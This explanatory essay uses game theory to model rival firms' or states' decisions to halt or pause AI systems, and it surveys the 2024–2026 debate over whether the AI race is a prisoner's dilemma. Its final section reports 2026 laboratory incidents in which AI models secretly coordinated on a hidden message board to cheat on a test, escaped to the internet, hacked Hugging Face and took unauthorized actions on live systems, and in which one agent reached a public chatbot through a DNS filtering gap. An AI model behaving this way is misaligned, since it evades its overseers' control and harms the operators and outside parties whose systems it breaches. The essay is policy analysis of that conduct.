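# Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken: models of the decision to switch off AI

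## The decision to halt and the four games it can be

The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and chicken are models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Political scientists have long applied them to arms races. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply them to two rivals, either firms or states, that must each decide whether to switch off a potentially dangerous AI system. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to switch off fails unless someone enforces it. In an assurance game, the agreement holds without enforcement once each side trusts the other. In chicken, each side does best by holding out until the other gives way. A government that wants both systems off therefore needs to know which game applies before it decides whether to send inspectors, send diplomats or do nothing.

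The *operator* is the firm or state that runs an AI system and can switch it off. To *halt* is to switch off a system that is already running or in use. In a *pause*, the operator stops developing more capable systems but keeps the existing ones running. Most published models are about pauses. The classification of games below applies to both decisions because it takes the value of each result as given. Those values may differ between the two, since a halt takes a working system away from people who use it.

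Part of the danger has to be shared. If a faulty system could hurt only its own operator, the harm would be private, and halting would remove it whatever the rival did. The risk is shared if the system might escape its operator's control and damage everyone's networks. An operator that halts alone then gives up its own system but still faces the risk from its rival's.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

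Two operators with two choices each can produce four results. Game theorists letter an operator's payoffs, where higher is better, as follows:

- T (for "temptation") is its result when it runs alone;
- R ("reward") is its result when both halt;
- P ("punishment") is its result when both run;
- S ("sucker's payoff") is its result when it halts alone.

An action is a *dominant strategy* if it is best whatever the rival does. If T exceeds R, running is better against a rival that halts. If P exceeds S, running is better against a rival that runs. Running is dominant when both conditions hold. A pair of choices is an *equilibrium* if neither operator gains by changing its own choice alone. A mutual halt is an equilibrium when R exceeds T. Such a halt is *self-enforcing*, meaning that it needs no outside penalty because neither side wants to break it.

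Two comparisons, R with T and P with S, almost entirely determine which game the operators are playing. Each can go either way, which gives four games. Deadlock is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which running is still dominant but the operators do not regret that both run.

| Game | Usual payoff order | If the rival halts | If the rival runs | What a mutual halt needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
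| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | run | run | enforcement |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | halt | run | trust |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | run | halt | restraint on both sides, under constant temptation to brinkmanship |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | halt | halt | nothing |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | run | run | different payoffs, since both prefer to run |

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye tells the story behind the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects apart, with enough evidence to convict both on a minor charge. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free and the partner gets a very heavy sentence; if both inform, both get a moderate one. Each does better by informing whatever the other does, so they end up with moderate sentences when they could both have had light ones by staying silent. Two operators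 in this position could sincerely agree to halt, and each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Within a country, the state can solve this kind of problem by compelling people to contribute. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence, which each citizen would rather leave others to fund and which the state funds through taxes. States have no such authority above them, so the parties to an agreement have to penalise violations themselves.

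The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Everyone's first choice is for all to stay, but a hunter may still doubt the others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, lists reasons for this doubt: the others may not understand the situation, may lack self-control when a rabbit appears, or may themselves distrust somebody in the group. Voicing the doubt makes matters worse, because a hunter who hears that he is suspected expects the others to leave, and then has good reason to leave first. An operator that publicly says its rival will never really halt may give that rival the same reason not to halt.

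In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each most wants to drive on while the other swerves, but a collision is the worst result for both. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each of them one side gives way. In the case of halting, one operator switches its system off while the other keeps its own running, and they quarrel over who gives way. This invites *brinkmanship*, which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), defines as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control. He pictures the brink as a curved slope on which a person may slip despite his best efforts, dragging down the adversary roped to him. The loss of control is essential because a threat to jump off a cliff is hard to believe, whereas someone who rocks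 a boat has already put both passengers in danger. An operator creates the same kind of danger when it keeps an unreliable system running and lets its rival know that the system is unreliable.

Harmony and deadlock get less attention because there is little to explain. In harmony each operator halts for its own reasons. (Oye uses the term when an actor would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, but an operator will halt unprompted as long as halting is dominant.) In deadlock no bargain to halt could make both sides better off. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that observers of a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why a common interest failed, and that observers of cooperation should consider harmony before asking how the parties overcame temptation. For example, two firms that switch off their AI systems in the same week may trust each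 other, or each may have been frightened by its own test results.

Scholars have long used these games to study arms rivalry. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two countries that both prefer peace could reason themselves into war. Barry O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, counts this analysis as the first significant game model in the field. According to O'Neill, the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to chicken, the teenage dare, in 1957, but Anatol Rapoport turned the dare into a payoff matrix only in 1965. In 1971 Glenn Snyder published an article on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics, and in 1978 Jervis compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and asked what makes cooperation more likely in each. O'Neill argues that strategists derived almost none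 of their nuclear doctrine from game theory, and that substantial models of international strategy mostly appeared after the doctrine had formed. The Cold War therefore provides rather little evidence about what happens when decision makers rely on these models.

### An illustration with four numbers

A small calculation gives a fair idea of what determines which of the games two operators are in. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk.

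Suppose that an operator which runs alone wins something worth V from its rival, such as customers or a military advantage, as long as no disaster happens. A disaster costs each side D, whoever caused it. Let p1 be the probability of disaster if one side runs and p2 the probability if both do. When both halt, nothing changes hands and nothing goes wrong. When both run, neither gains on the other but both bear the risk. The payoffs are then:

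- R = 0
- T = (1 − p1)V − p1·D
- S = −(1 − p1)V − p1·D
- P = −p2·D

The term p1·D appears in both S and T because an operator that halts alone is as exposed to its rival's system as the rival is. If V = 1 and D = 9, a disaster is nine times as bad as losing the contest, and four pairs of probabilities each give a different game.

| p1 | p2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.80 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.16 | prisoner's dilemma |
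| 2% | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | −1.80 | −1.16 | chicken |
| 15% | 20% | −0.50 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.20 | assurance game |
| 15% | 30% | −0.50 | 0 | −2.70 | −2.20 | harmony |

With a 2 percent risk of disaster, running alone is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80, which is better than the zero from a mutual halt. At 15 percent, running alone is worth −0.50, so an operator would rather halt if its rival has halted. But in the assurance game, an operator that expects its rival to run will run too, because it expects to lose 1.80 by running and 2.20 by halting alone. Both may therefore run and accept a one-in-five chance of disaster, even though each would have halted if the other had.

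Two boundaries separate the games. The first tells us when a mutual halt is self-enforcing. That requires R > T, which is to say

0 > (1 − p1)V − p1·D, or p1 > V/(V + D).

With V = 1 and D = 9 the boundary lies at 10 percent. The second boundary concerns a rival that is already running. Halting beats running against such a rival when S > P:

−(1 − p1)V − p1·D > −p2·D, or p2 > p1 + (1 − p1)V/D.

When p1 is 2 percent, p2 must exceed about 12.9 percent; when p1 is 15 percent, it must exceed about 24.4 percent. Both formulas depend on V and D only through their ratio. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as losing, a mutual halt would be self-enforcing once p1 passed 1 percent. If a disaster were only as bad as losing, p1 would have to pass 50 percent. Two people who agree about the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about which game is being played, because one of them places a higher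 value on winning.

The effect of danger on halting depends on two quantities. The risk from a single system determines whether a mutual halt will hold, while the *extra* risk from a second system, p2 − p1, determines whether to halt when the rival will not. Suppose the two systems fail independently, each with probability p1, so that p2 = 2p1 − p1². The second boundary simplifies to p1 > V/D, which is 11.1 percent with the numbers above. Below 10 percent the operators face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 11.1 percent they face harmony. Between these values lies a narrow range of assurance games, and chicken does not occur. Chicken requires dangers that compound. For example, two operators racing each other might both skip safety tests, making two systems far more than twice as risky as one. A wide range of assurance games requires dangers that overlap. If the same criminals could misuse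 either system, for instance, switching off only one would remove little of the risk.

Deadlock cannot occur in this illustration because running brings no income of its own, which keeps P below R. If each operator gains a benefit b from running, whether or not the rival runs, P becomes b − p2·D. In the example with probabilities of 2 and 5 percent, any b above 0.45 turns the prisoner's dilemma into deadlock. Both operators would then rather keep their systems on and take the risk, so an enforcement scheme would have nothing to enforce.

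### How much trust a mutual halt needs

"Each side must trust the other" is vague, and in an assurance game we can say how much. Let q be the probability an operator assigns to its rival's halting. Halting is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average and running is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Halting is better when q(R − T) exceeds (1 − q)(P − S), that is, when q is above the *critical belief*:

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

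In the assurance example, P − S is 0.40 and R − T is 0.50, so the critical belief is 0.40/0.90, or 44 percent. An operator that thinks its rival slightly more likely to run than to halt should therefore still halt. When the critical belief is below one half, game theorists call the mutual halt *risk-dominant*, meaning that an operator with no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the odds at even, does better to halt. Not every assurance game has this property. If p2 in the example falls from 20 to 16 percent, P rises to −1.44 and the critical belief to 60 percent. Both operators still prefer the mutual halt to any other outcome, but running alongside the rival is now less dangerous, so an operator at even odds will run.

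Schelling worked out a rule of this kind for surprise attack. A side should hold back as long as the odds that the other will attack are below the loss from attacking when the other would not have, divided by the loss from holding back when the other attacks. His main example gives each country 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack and −0.5 if it alone is attacked. This is an assurance game with a critical belief of one half. He then supposed that each country might attack even when it should not, for example through irrationality or an accidental launch, and that both countries know how likely this is.

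In Schelling's model, mutual fear does not turn a small chance of accident into a larger chance of war. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking when it should not, the value of peace drops from 1 to 0.64 and both still choose peace. At 80 percent each, the payoffs become a prisoner's dilemma and both attack. Both also attack if one has an 80 percent chance and the other 20, because the steadier country must strike in self-defence and the unsteady one knows it. The tipping point in his example is 50 percent, and in the halting example it would be 56. Below that point, the risk that an operator fails to carry out its own halt, because an engineer disobeys or a copy stays on, does not change its rival's choice. Above it, the bargain fails completely. This result depends partly on the assumption that both sides can see both probabilities, whereas real operators would have to guess at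 each other's.

The formula for the critical belief also shows what an operator or a government could change. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when the gains from mutual cooperation rise (a higher R), being exploited does less harm (a higher S), the gain from exploiting the other side falls (a lower T), or mutual defection does more harm (a lower P). Each of these changes lowers the critical belief. Large enough changes turn one game into another, as Oye notes of Jervis's examples. A prisoner's dilemma, for instance, becomes a stag hunt when R exceeds T. Schelling adds that a side may gain by spoiling its own chance of surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares this to two wary business partners who keep separate padlocks on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.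 An operator might likewise pay for equipment that lets its rival check that a data centre is switched off.

Jervis gives special weight to how bad it is to be exploited, because this also affects when a player must decide. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal may chase the rabbit even though he likes venison and trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do. Similarly, if S is only mildly bad, an operator can halt first and switch its system back on if the rival does not follow. But if halting alone would drive customers away for good within days, or leave an army defenceless within hours, the operator has to decide based on a guess about the rival. How quickly a halted system can return to service may therefore matter as much as how dangerous the system is.

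### Repetition, and the trouble with reading off the game

In the games so far, each operator decides once. Oye explains that repetition helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because a player who defects today can expect less cooperation tomorrow. The threat of losing that cooperation can replace outside enforcement. In chicken, repetition may hurt, because a driver who refuses to swerve today gains a reputation that makes others swerve later. Oye argues that a credible policy of answering like with like can offset this, but only if each side can tell whether the other has defected and controls its own organisation well enough to respond.

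It is doubtful how far repetition helps with halting. Oye's argument holds only if one round does not greatly change the payoffs of the next. He treats surprise attack as close to a single play, since an attack changes everything after it, and military budgets as closer to a repeated game. Switching off a system for a weekend after each safety alarm might resemble setting military budgets. But if one side kept its system running for six months while its rival's was off, it might gain a lead that no later retaliation could undo, and a disaster could end the repeated game altogether. In those cases the conclusion for the one-off prisoner's dilemma still applies, and the halt needs enforcement from the start.

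A harder problem is that nobody observes the payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, associates races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But Cobben and colleagues also had a language model sort the 1,612 valid entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction between several actors, and matched each of those with three of six standard games on average. The count is probably high, since the procedure was meant to be inclusive. Still, the ambiguity seems to lie more in the short descriptions of risk than in the games. When two people classified 30 fully written scenarios that spelled out how each side ranked the results, they agreed on 26. An ordinary account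 of two rivals with dangerous systems leaves that ranking out, and published authors disagree about which game describes the same AI race.

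## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma? The dispute of 2024 to 2026

The best-known argument about these games concerns building AI, not switching it off. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people at nearly everything. One camp holds that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma and cannot stop racing to build such systems even if both would like to. The other holds that they are in an assurance game and could stop if each trusted the other to stop too.

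### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the race argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He calls an international safety treaty fanciful. He reasons that a government that takes AGI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that it might never recover from falling a few months behind. So whatever persuades a government to sign the treaty also gives it a reason to break it. He expects any arms control arrangement to be unstable in a tight race, because "breakout" (a sudden dash by one side) is too easy.

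Aschenbrenner does not specify payoffs, and he mentions two motives: the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on that incentive. In a prisoner's dilemma, the incentive alone is enough to ruin a treaty. But fear can also ruin a treaty in an assurance game, so his forecast could be correct even if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Hunter Ash put the claim more sharply in a 2026 social media post. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026) quotes the post at length and then argues against it. Ash observes that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, so anyone who attacks it must expect retaliation. But if AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, Ash argues, building it is the same act as using it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and it loses permanently if its rival secretly builds an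 AGI that does what its makers want. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, turned the claim into a formal model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A, and the loser, which can still adopt the technology, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the extra danger of catastrophe.

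Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which we can call the racing edge. If the racing edge is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, Abraham and colleagues get what they call a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual caution, which makes it an assurance game. The title of their report describes only one of these two cases.

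Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. The racing edge is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. In the table below, T is the payoff to a country that accelerates alone, and S is the payoff to one that stays cautious alone.

| Cost if one accelerates | Cost if both do | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | assurance game |
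| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | harmony |

Only the top two rows belong to the RAND model, which assigns the same c whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore has no reason to hold back, because doing so would not reduce the damage. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if a second country's acceleration added to the risk, as the bottom two rows show.

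The formula for the critical belief from the previous section simplifies here to the racing edge divided by c. When c is 3, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be cautious too. When c is 5, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

### Why repetition weakens the dilemma

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing later cooperation cannot prevent cheating if the players know which round is the last. They will all cheat in that round because no punishment can follow, so they have no later cooperation to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AGI adds another complication because its arrival ends the game, so nobody can punish the winner afterwards.

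In the interim the countries earn returns from ordinary progress. If each has to commit to one pace for the whole race, caution is easier to sustain when these returns favour it and when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If they can react to each other, they might adopt a *grim trigger*: both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for ever. Suppose that the interim returns are the same whatever anyone does, and let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The RAND condition for the threat to work then reduces to

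c > a × (racing edge).

A side that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, but its cheating eventually brings on the harm of a reckless race either way. If that harm is 1 and the advantage is 2, the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat of a response still deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the round is below 50 percent. At 10 percent, cheating gains 0.2 on average and loses 1.

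A round here lasts as long as a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to do the same. So even if Aschenbrenner is right about the payoffs, his conclusion also requires breakout to be fast compared with detection, which he asserts at least for the period around superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues say that punishment can work only if countries can detect that their rivals are cheating. Neither the repeated game nor the one-off version is really about a pause, since the cautious countries in the RAND model keep building AGI, only more carefully.

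### The Manhattan Trap

The main reply to the race argument appeared a year before RAND's model, just after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what an advocate of racing to ASI has to believe, and argue that these beliefs count against racing.

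According to Katzke and Futerman, an advocate of racing to build ASI must assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require a way to defeat nuclear deterrence and a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match or obstruct a gradual one. The advocate must also assume that states understand all this and act for their own survival.

If the United States starts an ASI project, a well-informed China will see a threat to its existence and have a motive to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. China might not attack if it failed to grasp what ASI means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have nobody to beat. The United States might try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think it is too large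 to hide. China might also decide not to attack because it expects to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. If China can steal the research through spying, the United States loses its lead, and if it cannot, China has a stronger motive to attack.

If the project survives all this, its owners still have to control the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the owners are to fail, but argue that the advocate's own premise makes failure both worse and more likely. A system that can overpower every army is a mortal danger to its builder if it escapes control, and the sudden leap that would provide the military advantage leaves very little time to develop methods of control. Racing also draws effort away from that work.

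A controlled ASI would threaten the American political system as well. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over the world, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases this danger because it rewards speed and secrecy. Chinese leaders may worry about it less than American leaders, since they already hold most of the power in their country and have less to lose if power becomes more concentrated. They could still fear whoever in their own system ended up controlling the ASI.

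Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state will not build ASI if it believes its rival will not. The payoff for mutual restraint (R) then exceeds the payoff for building alone (T), which makes the game an assurance game. They call it a trust dilemma. They expect an agreement not to build ASI to need verification but probably no enforcement.

The argument works only against people who hold its premises. The prizes in the RAND model include markets, technical standards and ordinary military strength. Someone who wants AGI for these reasons has not assumed that it gives a decisive advantage, and need not accept that all of these dangers follow. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the benefits of AGI might instead come from spreading it gradually through an economy. The premise is disputed even for ASI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and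 Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even ASI would struggle to overcome. If he is right, both the prize and some of the danger are smaller, and the race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

The amount of trust the agreement would need is also less clear than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They write that the agreement could work with far from perfect verification, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But if we read the row player's number first, as is usual, their payoff table makes restraint the dominant choice, so the game is harmony. The two entries for unequal choices seem to have been swapped by mistake. If we swap them back, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, and the critical belief is one in nine, or 11 percent.

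But elsewhere Katzke and Futerman imagine the United States on the verge of building ASI. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the ASI if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. They treat these outcomes as equally bad and say that the United States would build. By the same arithmetic, it would refrain only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would also refrain. They use the example to show why a state might accept a risk to humanity, and it leaves out war and domestic upheaval. If those raised the total risk of building to 50 percent, the required confidence would fall to 50 percent. Whether imperfect verification is good enough therefore depends on the combined risk of losing control, war and domestic upheaval, which they do not estimate.

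### A threshold for the probability of disaster

Several other authors have questioned the race argument. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts did so in a 2023 essay for *Time*, *AI is not an arms race*. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues again that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view. Her claim is broader than the assurance answer because it would also be true in a harmony game, where a side should hold back even if its rival does not. Abraham and colleagues list Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) with *The Manhattan Trap* among the works that study when cooperation is both desirable for the two sides and stable. They report that proposals from this group include a global consortium modelled on Cold War arms control, with real-time access to leading models and penalties for defection. Those penalties would matter most if the game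 turned out to be a prisoner's dilemma.

Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy and credits Grace with making the point earlier, offers the simplest formal version. Two sides choose whether to build ASI. If neither does, nothing happens. A side that builds alone wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. With probability p, the winner loses control of its system and both sides suffer a disaster of size D. Otherwise, the winner takes something worth V from the loser. The payoffs are the same as in the previous section's illustration, with a single probability p in place of p1 and p2. The game therefore again changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when p exceeds V/(V + D), which is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

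This also answers Ash, because in this model restraint does not require the threat of retaliation. A side that might destroy itself by building already has a reason to refrain. Ash's figure of more than 50 percent is correct only for someone who values victory more than they fear doom. Papenhausen adds that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

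This is correct, but the fear of losing can still give a side strong reason to build. At the threshold, a 10 percent risk, T equals R and the critical belief is 100 percent, so a side would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint was even as good as building. In Papenhausen's model the critical belief is (1 − p)V/(pD), which falls as the danger rises. The next table gives it for V = 1 and D = 9. The last column keeps these values but makes losing three times as bad as winning is good.

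| Probability of disaster | Trust needed | Trust needed if losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

A 10 percent risk makes an agreement possible in principle, but a side that sees even odds of its rival holding back does better to hold back itself only if the risk is above about 18 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, a side that dreads defeat needs to be 62 percent sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 44 percent. Aschenbrenner and Ash both stress how terrible it would be to fall behind. That fear helps explain why two governments might race even in an assurance game, though it does not make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

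Papenhausen argues that the people in charge already believe the risks are large enough to make restraint possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given probabilities of 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the risk is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably non-negligible. These estimates support the argument less than they seem to. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk lies on the boundary of the prisoner's dilemma, and a risk described only as "not zero" is compatible with one. A company head may also think his own system is safer than his competitors', and whether he would rather join a mutual halt or run alone depends on the danger from his own system.

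### Where the two camps differ

The RAND model and Papenhausen's have much the same structure. In both, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game as the danger grows, and a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Papenhausen argues that the first ASI would defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. A single probability, p, can therefore replace both p1 and p2. P − S is then (1 − p)V, which is positive unless disaster is certain, so a side that expects its rival to build should build too. This rules out chicken and allows harmony only when p is 100 percent.

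The remaining dispute is largely about the size of a few quantities, including the value of victory. A reader of Papenhausen's post suggested that the value of winning (V) might be as great as the harm of doom (D), because the winner could direct enormous resources towards its own values, and because an individual leader might hope that ASI would save him from ageing and death. If V equals D, the threshold is 50 percent. Papenhausen replied that most government decision makers do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI laboratories might. If so, two firms could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in an assurance game over the same technology.

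The rivals may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and name this as a limitation. Suppose, with V = 1 and D = 9 again, that one government puts the probability of disaster at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The optimistic government expects to gain 0.50 by building alone, so it will build whatever the other does. The pessimistic one would have kept an agreement, but it will build too once it realizes that its rival will. It will also build if it is unsure about its rival but thinks the chance that it is an optimist is more than 56 percent. Sharing evidence about the danger could then do more good than promises, provided that the evidence persuades the optimist.

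Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke a race. If they are right, American advocates of racing may be underestimating the chance that China would show restraint, and in an assurance game this mistake can cause the race they fear.

### From not building to switching off

Even a halt that neither side wants to break works only if each knows that the other has halted. Katzke and Futerman borrow from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman the idea that inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that they learn how to attack the country they inspect. This is easier if a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and if the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project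 qualifies because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can observe, although they allow that training spread over many sites could change this. They add that ASI is separate from the economy only so long as nobody has developed it.

A system already in use fails that condition. Its operator may run it for hospitals, banks and the army in the same buildings as its other software, so an inspector might have to examine everything else there to confirm that one model is off. Customers would notice if a public product were withdrawn, but not if the company kept using the model internally. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Breakout is also easier, because an operator can restart a halted system as soon as it has the computers available, while a country that breaks a promise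 not to build one may need months to build it.

The payoffs also change, because a cautious developer in the RAND model still earns interim returns, while an operator that switches off a product loses the income from it for as long as the halt lasts. This makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The assumption that a second system adds no danger is also much less plausible when both systems are already running and neither can disable the other. Papenhausen grants, in reply to a reader, that if the loser's system could also cause disaster, the upper part of the range would become a harmony game. In the previous section's example with independent failures, that part began at 11.1 percent, so an operator that puts the danger from each system at 20 percent would have reason to switch its own off even if its rival did not.

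## The laboratory pauses of summer 2026: when halting pays whatever the rival does

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on AI. Neither made its pause conditional on the other's. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would have kept going, and in an assurance game, each would have stopped only if it expected the other to stop too. One explanation is that continuing had become dangerous for the firm itself. If the harm to the firm is large enough, halting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

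### What OpenAI stopped

One of these stops was a halt in the strict sense, because the system was already in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model the company had trained for long tasks and was using internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access to it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI tested its new controls by replaying some of the misbehaviour, that the controls caught far more of it, and that staff could inspect what the model was doing once it was back in use.

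A much larger stop followed a break-in. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a group of OpenAI's models taking a cybersecurity test set up a secret message board, swapped ideas for cheating throughout May and June, and eventually reached the internet. Staff took weeks to notice. They cleaned up the compromised system, but two days later the models broke out again undetected. OpenAI shut them down only after they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July.

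OpenAI then cut off its most advanced models in its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay to Astra's release the same day. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller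 experiments on 1 September.

On 20 September, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) got out again. Its training task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one about the capital of France, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

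OpenAI abandoned that model's training, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

In September, OpenAI also decided not to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This was neither a halt nor a pause, since the public had never used the model and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to keep refining it.

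### What Anthropic stopped, and whether either firm waited for the other

Anthropic's pauses followed accidents in tests that other organisations ran. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because someone had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the testers could measure their capabilities.

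Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal tests too. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring.

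Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. So a rival also paused, but this does not mean the two firms were cooperating. OpenAI's published conditions for ending its September pause were confirming the repair and testing the system further. Anthropic likewise restarted work as it installed new safeguards. A firm in an assurance game would have cared at least as much about whether its rival was still paused.

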